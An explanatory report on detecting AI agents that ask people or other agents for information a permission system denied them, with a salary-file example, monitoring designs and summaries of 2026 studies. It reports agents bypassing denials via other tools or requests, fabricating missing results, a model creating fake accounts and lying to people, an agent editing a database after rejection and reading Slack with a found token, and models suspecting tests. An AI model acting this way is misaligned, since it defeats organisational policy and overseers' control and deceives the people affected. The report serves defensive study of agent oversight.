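# Detecting AI agents that ask people or other agents for information a system denied them

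## What does it mean for an agent to ask for information it was denied?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to do things like read files, query databases, run code or send messages. The organisation that deploys an agent normally limits what it can reach with these tools, and the software around the agent blocks attempts to go past those limits. But the blocked information usually exists elsewhere too, such as in a colleague's spreadsheet, an inbox or another department's database. If an agent can't open a salary file, it can still message someone who has access and ask for the salaries.

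An agent that asks a person or another agent for information a system denied it may be doing what a sensible employee would do, or it may be defeating the purpose of the block. People who run agents therefore want to notice such requests, preferably before anyone answers them. The requests are hard to spot, mostly because they look ordinary and partly because of how agents work.

### The loop, the check and the denial

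*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

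The host is the program around the model, and the model receives only the text about the session that the host gives it. When the prompt grows too long, the host replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost when this happens. The exact words of an early denial could presumably be lost in the same way.

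Before the host runs a tool, it checks the call against a policy. In the toolkit that Anthropic publishes for building agents on Claude, a call can pass through six steps:

1. Hooks, small programs of the organisation's own, can block the call outright.
2. Deny rules come next, and a match here ends the matter even if a hook approved the call.
3. Ask rules send the call to the surrounding application for confirmation.
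4. The permission mode settles how much goes through without a prompt.
5. Allow rules approve calls that somebody has cleared in advance.
6. Whatever remains goes to a function in the application, which gives the final yes or no.

The rules mostly match on the name of a tool and on its arguments, for instance a file path.

If the check fails, the host does not run the tool and instead sends the model a short message saying that it denied the call. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai et al., 2026) traces this message through the source code of three hosts. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a denial takes the same code path as a tool error. Google's Gemini CLI puts the denial in an error field and does not show the model its internal label for a policy violation. Codex returns a call blocked by a hook under the same error type it uses for other tool failures. So the model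 receives a denial ("you may not have this") and a fault ("the disk is busy") as the same kind of object, and only the wording distinguishes them.

Tool errors are meant to keep an agent working. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and its documentation page *Errors* describes a tool error as a result that the model reads and recovers from. One of the standard's design proposals moved another class of errors into this channel, and its contributors argued that this would let models correct themselves and finish tasks without human help. A denial therefore reaches the agent through the same channel as errors that the agent is expected to fix and retry. The wording of a denial does affect how models respond, though unevenly. According to Anthropic, Claude typically either tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

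*AC4A* (2026), which presents a permission system for agents, treats denials as part of normal operation, since the user may not have granted the permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options. In the system's "Ask" mode, the agent is meant to respond to a denial by asking the user for the missing permission and, where it can, telling them exactly which access the system denied.

### The salary file

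Suppose a finance manager asks a budgeting agent to draft next year's budget for the engineering department. The agent can read the headcount plan and last year's totals. It then tries to open the engineering salary file, which lists each engineer's pay by name, and the host returns a denial: company policy does not give this agent access to individual salaries. With the budget still unfinished, the agent writes four messages.

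| Addressee | Message |
|---|---|
| Its user, the finance manager | "I don't have access to the engineering salary file. Could you paste in the figures, or arrange access for me?" |
| A payroll clerk | "Hi, I'm putting together the engineering budget. Could you send me each engineer's current salary by noon?" |
| The HR portal's request form | "Data needed: engineering salaries, by name. Reason: annual pay review." |
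| The payroll department's agent | "Return name, grade and base salary for every employee in engineering." |

All four messages ask for the denied content, meaning the information that the denial was meant to withhold, in any file or wording. The salaries are denied content whether they appear in the original spreadsheet or in an email typed by a clerk. The social route is getting denied content by asking a person or another agent for it, and the addressee is the person or agent who receives the request. Whether any of these messages is improper depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as who may decide that the agent can have the figures.

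The setting is plausible. In one of the 43 test scenarios that Lian and colleagues wrote, an agent looks up an employee's salary without authorisation. In another, a requester obtains access to salary reviews.

Messages reach the four addressees in different ways. The agent can ask its user a question without a tool, since the message that ends a run of the loop may be a follow-up question, as Bolin notes. Some hosts also provide a tool for asking the user questions. Anthropic's tool, AskUserQuestion, goes through the permission check like other tools, and in a mode that never prompts anyone, the host denies the question.

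A message to the payroll clerk is always a tool call: the agent calls an email or chat tool, and the request for the salaries is one of the arguments. The request form works in much the same way, except that the agent may not know whether a person will read the entry next week or a script will return the data within a second. Forms also have required fields, so if one is marked "reason", the agent will enter some reason.

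The payroll agent has its own tools and credentials and can answer at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern: an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to act on its behalf, and the second agent mistakes the request for an authorized instruction. It also notes that the pattern is not specific to AI and can get round many other kinds of process. Researchers have begun to build test environments for it. For example, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulate a company in which agents delegate work to more privileged agents.

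### Why access control misses it

An agent that is denied a salary file can still get the figures by asking a clerk who has access to it. The clerk opens the file, and the file server confirms that the clerk's credentials are valid. The clerk pastes the figures into an email, and the mail server confirms that the clerk may write to the agent's address. The agent then reads its own inbox, as its permissions allow. Each of these checks gives the correct result, but the system doesn't check again whether the agent may read the file, because the agent never tries to open it again.

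Access control has an old limitation. As Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) observed in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, it restricts the release of information from its container "but not its propagation" afterwards. One standard type of access control, *discretionary access control (DAC)*, even allows people to pass information on by design. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes DAC as a policy under which someone with access to information may, among other things, share it with others.

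Mandatory access control is a stricter alternative in which every piece of data carries a security label that follows it through each computation. In principle, this would let a mail system stop the clerk's message. Sabelfeld and Myers judged the approach too restrictive for general use, because labels can only become more restrictive as data is processed, so even results that nobody needs to protect end up marked secret. A label on a file also can't stop a clerk from typing the number from memory.

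Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that each trust boundary needs its own authorisation decision. Permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else. That seems right. In the clerk's case, the system checks only whether the clerk may read the information, and the clerk must decide whether to send it based only on the agent's message.

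Lian and colleagues propose something close to having the host remember each denial. They distinguish an effect, which is a change that the policy governs, from a path, which is a tool call that brings the effect about. They argue that a denial should apply to the effect, so that once the host has denied it, no later call in the session should produce it, whichever tool the call uses. This works well for keeping a file out of a certain folder, provided that the host can recognise the effect from the call.

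The idea is harder to apply when the agent asks a person or another agent for the information. The immediate effect of emailing a payroll clerk is only to deliver a message. The host denied a different effect, letting the agent see the salaries, which happens later, if at all, and the clerk makes the call that opens the file. To connect the email with the earlier denial, the host would have to work out from the text that the email asks for the salaries, which no rule about tool names and file paths does.

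### Three neighbouring behaviours

An agent has other ways to continue after a denial, and they call for different defences.

An agent that retries makes the same call again, perhaps with corrected arguments. An agent that switches tools gets the same result through a call that the host's rules do not cover. For example, an agent that Lian and colleagues tested could not move a customer list into a vendor's folder, so it copied the list there instead. An agent can also infer the denied content from data it is permitted to read, for example by comparing the department's payroll total before and after one engineer left.

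In all of these cases, the agent gets the content through its own calls or calculations. When it instead asks a person or another agent to supply the content, the attempt leaves a written request.

### Monitors, messages and trajectories

A monitor can use that written request as evidence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor as a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful. It is often another language model with instructions about what to look for. The monitors studied in the paper read only text, not the agent's internal computations.

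A message is defined by its sender, receiver and content. The receiver may be the user, a tool, or an outside party such as another agent or a human third party. An email to a payroll clerk counts as a message even though the agent sends it through a tool call. A trajectory, which Pramod and colleagues call a trace, is the full record of a session, including its messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning.

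In their account, a monitor has three parts. The view is the portion of the trajectory that the monitor reads. The cadence is the set of points at which it gives a verdict, for instance after every message from the agent. The scoring function turns what the monitor has read into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their experiments. The operator picks a threshold, and the first alert comes at the first message whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

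A message-level monitor judges each outgoing message on its own, which is the narrowest useful view. A trajectory-level monitor judges each message or action in the context of the whole session. Suppose the denial is the seventh item in a session and the note to the payroll clerk is the twelfth. The message-level monitor sees only a polite request for salary figures from an agent doing a budget, and might give it a 3. The trajectory-level monitor also sees the earlier denial, and might give the note an 8. With the threshold at 6, only the trajectory-level monitor raises an alert. (These scores are invented.) A message-level monitor can detect the problem in the message to the finance manager, however, because its first sentence mentions the missing access.

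*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the standard argument for looking at the sequence of actions. Reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but reading a document that contains credentials and then sending an email can be a leak. The paper's monitor keeps a running record of, among other things, the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far. Detecting an agent that asks others for information it was denied requires a slightly different record, one of what the agent tried and failed to get. When the host denies the salary file, the agent has accessed nothing, so by *SafetyDrift*'s measure the session looks as harmless as before.

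The host already inspects each tool call before running it, so it can hold an email, a form submission or a call to another agent until the monitor has checked it, and block a request before it reaches the recipient. But a question in the agent's closing message to its user is not a tool call, so a host that monitors only tool calls will miss it.

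## When is asking legitimate, and when does it get round the denial?

When a system denies an agent a file, someone in the organisation can usually reverse that decision. The agent respects the denial if it goes to that person and explains what happened. It gets round the denial if it obtains the same content from someone who has no right to make the decision, or who doesn't know that a decision is needed.

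Four questions tell these cases apart:

1. Does the addressee have authority to release? This is the right to decide that this agent may have this content, which is more than being able to read it.
2. May the agent ask for the content through this channel?
3. Does the message disclose the denial?
4. Are the identity and purpose given in the message true?

No standard lists these four together. They come from work on access control, from a theory of privacy, and from the rules that AI developers publish for their models.

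A request that passes on all four counts is a transparent request, which states the denial and asks for the content from someone with the authority to release it. That person's decision stands. If the addressee lacks that authority, honesty can't make the release valid, but it lets the addressee decline or pass the request on. A false identity or purpose is a pretext, and it undermines even a "yes" from the right person, because that person didn't approve the real request. Leaving out the denial does similar but less obvious damage, because an addressee who knew that the system had already denied the agent access would probably check before answering.

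The questions apply to the request, not to the agent's motives. An agent may omit the denial in good faith, for instance because the host cut it from the prompt when summarising a long session, but whoever it asks still lacks a fact that matters to the decision.

### The salary messages again

Whether the budgeting agent's four messages are legitimate depends on what the company permits. Suppose that only the head of HR may decide who is given individual salary figures. The finance manager may open the salary file to check spending but may not share it with anyone. The payroll clerk and the payroll agent can read salaries to run the payroll. The budgeting agent may email colleagues and use the HR form, but nobody has cleared it to query other departments' agents.

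| Addressee | Authority to release? | Permitted channel? | Discloses the denial? | True identity and purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager (the user) | No: may read the file but not share it | Yes | Partly: mentions missing access but not the policy | Yes |
| Payroll clerk | No | Yes | No | True purpose, but no sign that an AI agent is writing |
| HR request form | Yes, if the head of HR decides on each entry | Yes | No | No: the agent is drafting a budget, not a pay review |
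| Payroll agent | No | No | No | Gives neither |

The message to the clerk contains no false statement, but the request still isn't legitimate, because the agent sent the form to the right office with the wrong reason. The request would have been legitimate if the agent had entered "engineering budget; the system denied me this file under company policy" on the same form.

The agent's message to the finance manager is the hardest of the four to judge. It is the most honest, but it contains two requests that deserve different verdicts. "Could you paste in the figures" invites the manager to break the company's rule, while "or arrange access for me" asks the manager to take the matter to someone who can decide it. A busy manager who already has the file open will probably paste the figures. The agent could instead have written, "Company policy denies me the engineering salary file. I can work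 from last year's total, or you could ask the head of HR whether I may have the figures."

Zhou and Zhang reason that a user who gives an agent a task delegates part of the user's own authority to it, within the limits of organisational policy. The manager has no authority to share the salaries, so cannot delegate it. They also distinguish information that helps an agent decide something from permission to do it. In one of their examples, a workflow asks a source whether a draft has approval for release outside the company, and the source may answer only "yes" or "no". That answer can lead to the release of confidential data, so the system must check that the source has the right to give it, just as it must check the manager's right to say "sure, go ahead".

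They also describe what an agent should try before it asks for more access. For a given goal, the agent looks for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions that the plan needs and G is the set that the agent currently holds. A budget built from named salaries needs a permission outside G. A budget that applies an expected pay rise to last year's total doesn't. If no adequate plan fits within G, the agent can propose a limited extension of its access, negotiate a reduced result, or ask for clarification. So the agent has more options after a denial than giving up or looking for the salaries elsewhere, and sometimes it won't need the denied content at all.

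### Contextual integrity and need to know

How the salaries reach the agent can matter even if the clerk may read them and the agent has an honest use for them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential explanation of why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her view, people object to information being shared only when the sharing breaks the norms of the setting in which they gave it. Patients expect a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but would be appalled if the doctor sent them to an employer.

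Contextual integrity describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Examples of transmission principles are "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" and "because a court ordered it". Changing any of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

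If the payroll clerk replies with the figures, the clerk is the sender, the budgeting agent is the recipient, the information is pay by name, and the people it concerns are the engineers, who take no part in any of the four conversations. The condition for sharing is that someone asked politely and mentioned a budget, but the company's norm requires the head of HR to have approved the recipient. If the clerk sent only the department's total, the type of information would change and the objection would mostly disappear.

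The theory accounts for most of the test. Authority and channel are part of the transmission principle. A false identity misdescribes the recipient, and a false purpose makes a condition appear to be met when it isn't. Disclosure of the denial doesn't clearly fit any of the theory's five parameters, but the sender learns from it that the organisation has already refused this recipient this content.

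Contextual integrity is weak here because it relies on settled norms, and people have had little time to form any about AI agents. People will disagree in good faith about whether pasting salaries into an agent's chat is like opening them in a spreadsheet or like emailing them to a contractor. A written policy at least settles the question inside one company, and a denial is evidence of what that policy is.

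*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this kind of judgement into the agent's software. A separate reasoning component would weigh the requester's identity and relationship to the agent, the setting, the intent behind the request, and the applicable legal, ethical and cultural norms. In the paper's example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of the same quarterly financial report. The manager gets specific figures and client information, while the analyst gets an overview that omits the sensitive figures and masks the client names.

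Partial release of this kind would suit the budgeting agent, since a payroll system could return a total. But the proposal is a position paper with no implementation or test. Its component for judging intent would rely partly on what the requester writes, which is easy to fake, so it could accept "annual pay review" as readily as a clerk would.

Li and colleagues also want the component to enforce the need-to-know principle, which is older and stricter. Under a 2009 US executive order, people can see classified information only if they have been found eligible, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know. The last condition means someone has determined that they require the specific information for an authorised task, so being senior or generally trustworthy isn't enough.

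Under the American rules for contractors, an authorised holder of the information decides whether a recipient needs to know it, but only if the recipient has passed the other checks. The rules therefore don't support letting the payroll clerk decide, because the budgeting agent has failed the equivalent of the eligibility check and the clerk doesn't know it. The need-to-know test also counts against the agent, because a departmental budget rarely requires anybody's name.

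### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have begun to write down how their models should behave when something blocks them. These rules are mostly general, and some address denials more directly than others.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its core framework, the Chain of Command, determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Developers rank above users. A company that deploys an agent normally counts as the developer, so a restriction it writes into the agent's instructions outranks a finance manager's wish to get the budget done. Under the same framework, agents that must fill in details for themselves should control their side effects carefully. The September 2025 version added that agents working with high autonomy must keep to an agreed scope, which includes what data they may access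 and when they must stop for approval.

This ranking is awkward to apply to denials, because a host's denial normally reaches the model as the result of a tool call, and the Model Spec gives text in tool results no authority of its own. That rule guards against instructions that might be planted in a web page or document, but it also means the model has to work out that a denial reflects the wishes of the company that deployed it. The company can avoid this problem by also putting the restriction in the agent's standing instructions.

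Anthropic addresses the situation more explicitly in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which includes a denied permission as an example of the obstacles Claude will meet in long tasks. Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of reasoning its way to the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply, and would rather Claude say plainly that it can't do the task than subvert the safeguard. If an agent that lacks the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself.

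The constitution rules out false identities and purposes almost entirely. Semafor quotes its rule that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The same article shows that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In safety testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model created fake accounts to urge a developer to accept malicious code, then told people that it had made an innocent mistake. The institute was testing offensive hacking, so the model was in a sense doing its assigned task, but it lied to real people.

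Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct has the bluntest rule of the three, which is that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", September 2026). The code also takes priority over users' preferences and any specific task, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*. It should guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it appeared, so it is evidence of what the company intends and not of how its models act.

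Anthropic and Microsoft would both rather an agent leave a budget unfinished than circumvent a safeguard, and OpenAI's agreed scope is consistent with that preference. The agent must still judge whether emailing payroll is a workaround or a reasonable question. A rule against workarounds could also make an agent so timid that it stops without telling anyone who could help. An agent avoids both problems by telling the right person that it was denied the information.

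### Protocol channels for asking

Some protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other include a formal way to stop and ask. An agent that asks this way is probably using a permitted channel.

The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool's server request information from the user during a task. The server sends a message and a description of the fields to fill in. The user's application displays the request and should make clear which server sent it. The user can provide the information, decline, or dismiss the request without choosing. The server receives the outcome and continues or stops accordingly.

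The protocol's June 2025 version, which introduced elicitation, barred servers from using it to request any sensitive information. The November 2025 version split elicitation into two modes. Servers still may not use the first, form mode, to request secrets such as passwords, access keys or payment credentials. The second mode handles these by sending the user to a web page to deal with the service directly, so the secret never passes through the agent's application.

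These limits mainly protect the user's own credentials from a careless or malicious server. Salaries are sensitive in the everyday sense, but they are nothing like the protocol's examples, so a developer could easily conclude that form mode may be used to ask for them. Elicitation can establish that the software asked openly and that the user agreed, but the server can't tell whether the user had the right to share the information. The company has to determine that some other way.

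Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, has a closer equivalent to a denial. Each task that one agent gives another has a state, such as "working" or "completed". The state "auth-required" means that the task has paused, rather than failed, until somebody provides further authentication or authorisation. The agent that set the task has to obtain what is missing, normally outside the conversation so that credentials don't appear in the agents' messages. If that agent is itself working for another, it can pause its own task in the same way, and the request goes up the chain until it reaches someone who can grant it.

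If the payroll agent answered the budgeting agent's query with "auth-required", the request could still reach the head of HR, but only if the payroll agent recognised that approval was needed. A separate state, "input-required", is for when the agent only lacks information. The distinction matters for denials because any user can supply a missing department code, but very few can give permission to see salaries.

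Zhou and Zhang point out that both protocols standardise how the parties identify themselves and the broad scope of their access, but that finer limits on particular operations need extra mechanisms. The payroll agent could therefore confirm that it is talking to the finance department's budgeting agent, but not be able to tell from the protocol whether that agent may receive names alongside salaries.

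### Does the user's consent lift the denial?

People who build permission systems often treat the user as the final judge. They argue that the agent works for the user and can have whatever the user chooses to give it. The finance manager could read the salaries and type a total into the budget by hand, so it seems pedantic to stop the manager from letting the agent add them up. Access rules are also often too broad. Unlike the manager, whoever wrote the salary rule may never have thought about budgets.

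The opposing view is that the organisation's policy binds the user as well. The manager's permission to read the file came with conditions, and an agent that accepts pasted salaries helps the manager to break them. Pasting also exposes more than typing a total would, because the named figures enter the agent's prompt, pass to whichever company runs the model, and may remain in logs or in the agent's memory. The engineers never agreed to any of this. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of Iterate.ai, leans towards this view in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*. Sathianathan sees the challenge for regulated industries as making compliance take precedence "even when users would prefer otherwise".

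Part of the disagreement is about how well a user's approval works as a safeguard. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, reports a study of this with about 200 people in the United States. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share with which tools. They could allow or refuse sharing, either once or always. In five of the questions, the researchers added data that the task did not need.

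Participants approved most requests, but how freely they did so depended heavily on the type of task. They chose "always share" in 56% of decisions about entertainment and 22% about finance. When a work task needed data from a cloud drive, they agreed to share it 87% of the time, mostly for that occasion only. They were warier of obviously sensitive items, and withheld social security numbers in about 46% of cases even though the task required them.

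Participants' judgement of what a task needed was much less reliable. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they believed the task needed it, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly saw that it didn't. Only 19% of participants made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data types they saw.

These people had reason to be careful, because the researchers had asked about their privacy concerns beforehand and warned them with each decision that the assistant might collect data it did not need. But the scenarios were imaginary, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be with their real bank details. The bigger limitation in applying the study to denials is that it concerned people's own data. A finance manager deciding about other people's salaries has less to lose personally and a budget to finish, so they may well approve requests more easily,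 though the study didn't test this.

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a user's decision, so that the assistant doesn't have to keep asking. It was right 85% of the time, and 94% of the time when its confidence was high. That could spare people many prompts about their own calendars and playlists. But it would be a poor substitute for permission to open a company's salary file, because even a correct prediction shows only what the manager would like to happen.

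Whether asking is legitimate depends mostly on whose rule the denial enforces. If the agent can't read the manager's own calendar because the manager never turned on access, the manager's consent is enough. *AC4A*'s "Ask" mode is built for that situation. If the rule belongs to the company, the manager's consent is a reason for the head of HR to look at the request, but the head of HR still has to approve it. An agent often can't tell the two cases apart because both return the same "permission denied" message. Hosts could easily fix much of this by naming, in each denial, the person who can lift it.

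## What do agents do after a denial?

When a system denies an agent a file, the agent can report the denial and stop, try another way to get the same result, make up an answer, or ask somebody for the content. Several research groups measured the first three in 2026. Nobody seems to have published how often agents ask people for denied content, so most of the evidence is about how readily agents continue a task after being blocked.

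### Comparing denials with faults

In *From Denial to Detour*, the most careful study so far, Lian and colleagues investigated why agents continue after a denial. An agent might mistake the denial for a fault, find another route by itself, or learn of one from the error message.

The researchers wrote 43 scenarios about files, email, payments, cloud access, code, and customer and employee records. In each scenario, a user makes a request, the agent's first tool call fails, and a second tool could produce the same result. The researchers varied the explanation for the failure. The agent learned that the host's policy forbade the action, that there was a technical problem, or only that the call had failed.

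The experiment also varied what the agent could see next. In some runs the second tool was missing. In others it was available but nothing drew attention to it. In the rest, a sentence of recovery advice mentioned it, either in the failed tool's message or in the output of an unrelated tool. Together, the variations made 12 combinations. Nine models went through each scenario five times per combination, except for some missing runs for one model, for a total of 23,056 runs. The tools were simulated, and a script determined each outcome from the agent's tool calls.

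Switching to the second tool is the right response to a fault, because the user wants the result and no rule forbids it. After a denial the same switch is a bypass, because the policy forbids the result whichever tool produces it. The study therefore uses three measures:

- bypass rate = P(switch | denial)
- recovery rate = P(switch | fault)
- discrimination = recovery rate − bypass rate

An ideal agent would have a bypass rate of 0% and a recovery rate of 100%. An agent that always gives up also has a bypass rate of 0%, but it is useless when a disk is busy. Its discrimination is zero, as is that of an agent that always carries on.

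The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model switched tools, for the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests. The GPT models are OpenAI's, and the Kimi models come from the Chinese company Moonshot. "With advice" means the failed tool's message contained the advice.

| Model | Denial, no advice | Fault, no advice | Denial, with advice | Fault, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29 | 38 | 100 | 99 |
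| kimi-k2.6 | 30 | 67 | 88 | 95 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 22 | 50 | 86 | 99 |
| gpt-5-nano | 15 | 65 | 77 | 97 |
| gpt-6-luna | 19 | 53 | 75 | 94 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 3 | 17 | 72 | 95 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4 | 21 | 46 | 84 |
| kimi-k3 | 18 | 55 | 17 | 62 |
| deepseek-flash | 6 | 27 | 3 | 43 |

Without advice, agents bypassed the denial in 3% to 30% of runs. Every model switched less often after a clearly stated denial than after a fault. When the message gave no reason, each model's switch rate was within nine percentage points of its rate after a fault. Agents seem to carry on by default unless the message clearly states the denial, so a denial that reads like an ordinary error may not stop them.

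### One sentence of advice

Tool developers are often told to write helpful error messages, and suggesting another tool does help agents recover from faults. Lian and colleagues added the same sentence to denial and fault messages, to the effect that another tool could do the job if this one was unavailable. Bypass rates then rose to between 46% and 100% for seven of the nine models.

The sentence worked nearly as well in the output of an unrelated tool, where the same seven models bypassed the denial in 47% to 97% of runs. The advice didn't have to be persuasive. Cutting it there to a bare mention of a related tool lowered gpt-6-luna's bypass rate only from 83% to 76%, though gpt-4o-mini's fell further, from 97% to 59%.

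The paper's explanation is that an agent with a way to continue stops considering why the call failed. This fits gpt-4o-mini well, which, when given advice, switched almost every time regardless of why the call failed. It fits gpt-5.6-luna less well, because advice increased that model's recoveries more than its bypasses, raising its discrimination from 17 to 38 points. The model was still using the reason for the failure, yet it bypassed 46% of denials. A good discrimination score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can safely handle denials unsupervised.

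Kimi-k3 and deepseek-flash ignored the advice after a denial, but they recovered from only 62% and 43% of faults, compared with 84% to 99% for the other models. No model had both a low bypass rate and a high recovery rate. After a denial with advice, deepseek-flash replied in text instead of calling a tool in 90% of runs. In some of those replies, it may have asked the user for access or for the content itself. The script checked only tool calls, so it counted such requests as stopping.

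Agents showed no sign of being more careful when more was at stake. The researchers rated 24 scenarios as high-risk, for instance because the action would expose sensitive data, destroy audit evidence or move money without approval. When the denial included advice, the bypass rate across all nine models was 62% for high-risk actions, 60% for medium-risk actions and 48% for low-risk actions, though the low-risk figure means little because there were only three such scenarios. The six OpenAI models also bypassed 40% to 80% of denials when the user's request was itself improper, such as a request to delete the user's own access log.

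A small test with real software gave more mixed results. An agent running gpt-4o-mini was told to put a customer list in a folder that an outside vendor collects, which company policy forbade. Without advice, it stopped in all ten runs. With advice, it put the file there in nine of ten, using a tool that neither the advice nor the host's rule had named. The researchers concluded that the advice mattered less as an instruction than as a sign that the goal was still achievable. The two newer models in this test often copied the file without triggering the denial. They were denied in only nine runs between them and never placed the file afterwards, so the strongest result in real software comes from one small, older model.

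Advice of this kind is fairly common in practice. In public policy files for Google's Gemini CLI, at least 62 of 403 distinct denial messages included a suggestion for another way to continue. Most of these suggestions were harmless, such as editing a template instead of a secret file. The experiment's advice condition is therefore realistic, but most denials don't include advice, and the rates without advice are probably a better guide to those cases.

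The study also used low-cost models, three of them with reasoning switched off, so stronger models may well do better. But price and release date didn't predict the results within the study, and its newest OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, was among those that followed the advice.

### Coding agents and bare errors

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under restrictions like those companies impose on their staff. The agents attempted the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Under the strictest policy, they could reach only approved websites, could write to only a few folders, and had no administrator rights. The operating system enforced these limits. Nobody told the agents that there was a policy, and they saw only ordinary system errors.

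About a third of the trials under this policy, 675 of 2,051, hit at least one block. On the 82 tasks that the policy still allowed an agent to solve, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Very little of that drop came from giving up:

| Outcome (% of runs) | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 |
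| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The agents were especially persistent when they ran into website restrictions. Trials that hit these restrictions averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for trials that hit limits on administrator rights. For one agent on two tasks, the researchers also read the run records to find out why costs had roughly tripled. They attributed 97% of the increase to the agent abandoning the blocked path and building a workaround.

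*Permission Denied* provides good evidence that agents persist after a denial, but only weak evidence that they defy it. A workaround can comply with the policy. For example, an agent that can't install a program for the whole machine may build it in its own folder, which the policy allows, and the benchmark rightly counts this as success. The policy also left every file readable, so it was mostly there to prevent tampering, not to keep secrets.

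Its count of early stops may also miss some honest failures. A failed run counted as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth of runs for its task. An agent that tried for an hour and then reported that it was blocked would normally appear under "wrong solution". The agents also ran without a user present, so they had nobody to ask.

Studies of ordinary tool failures show the same persistence. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), agents treated failures as temporary and repeated the call with small changes, without working out whether the problem would last. Some finished the task anyway, including one that converted units from memory without calling the tool.

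Worse, some agents make up the missing result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports this in 6% to 26% of runs with a fault. The type of failure mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated most often, up to 38%, when a failure returned part of the data, and mostly admitted that they had failed after a hard denial. If this holds more widely, a budgeting agent that can't open the salary file may be more likely to admit failure than one that finds half the salary column blank.

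### Frontier models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much stronger models than those in Lian and colleagues' experiments. Two of its tests begin just after something has blocked the agent.

One test uses Auto-review, a feature of Codex in which a second model checks certain commands. When the reviewer blocks a command, it sends the agent its verdict and an instruction to avoid substantially similar actions. The agent may then end the task or look for a safer alternative. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In a later run of a slightly updated test, the rates were 7.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

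In the other test, the restriction comes from the agent's environment, for example as an "access denied" error or a content policy notice. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that might have stopped the agents in ordinary use. Astra's rate stayed between 15% and 17% across simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year.

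The large gap between 5% and 64% for the same model fits the idea that agents respect a denial far more when it spells out what they must not do. But the two tests used different situations and different definitions of failure. Looking for a safer alternative was acceptable after an Auto-review denial but counted against the agent in the other test. The wording probably explains some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from these tests.

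OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks with both models, using simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, both tiny shares of the total. But flags for searching for credentials were more frequent for Astra.

Some of the serious cases look much like a bypass after a denial. In one, the normal route for adding test users to a workspace rejected Astra's request, and Astra made the change in the underlying database without asking. In another, Astra found a service's secret token while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user had asked for debugging and had not clearly allowed this. Astra got the messages through its own tool calls, without asking a colleague who could have declined.

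If a model suspects it is being tested, low rates in such tests may make it look better behaved than it is. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is somewhat reassuring.

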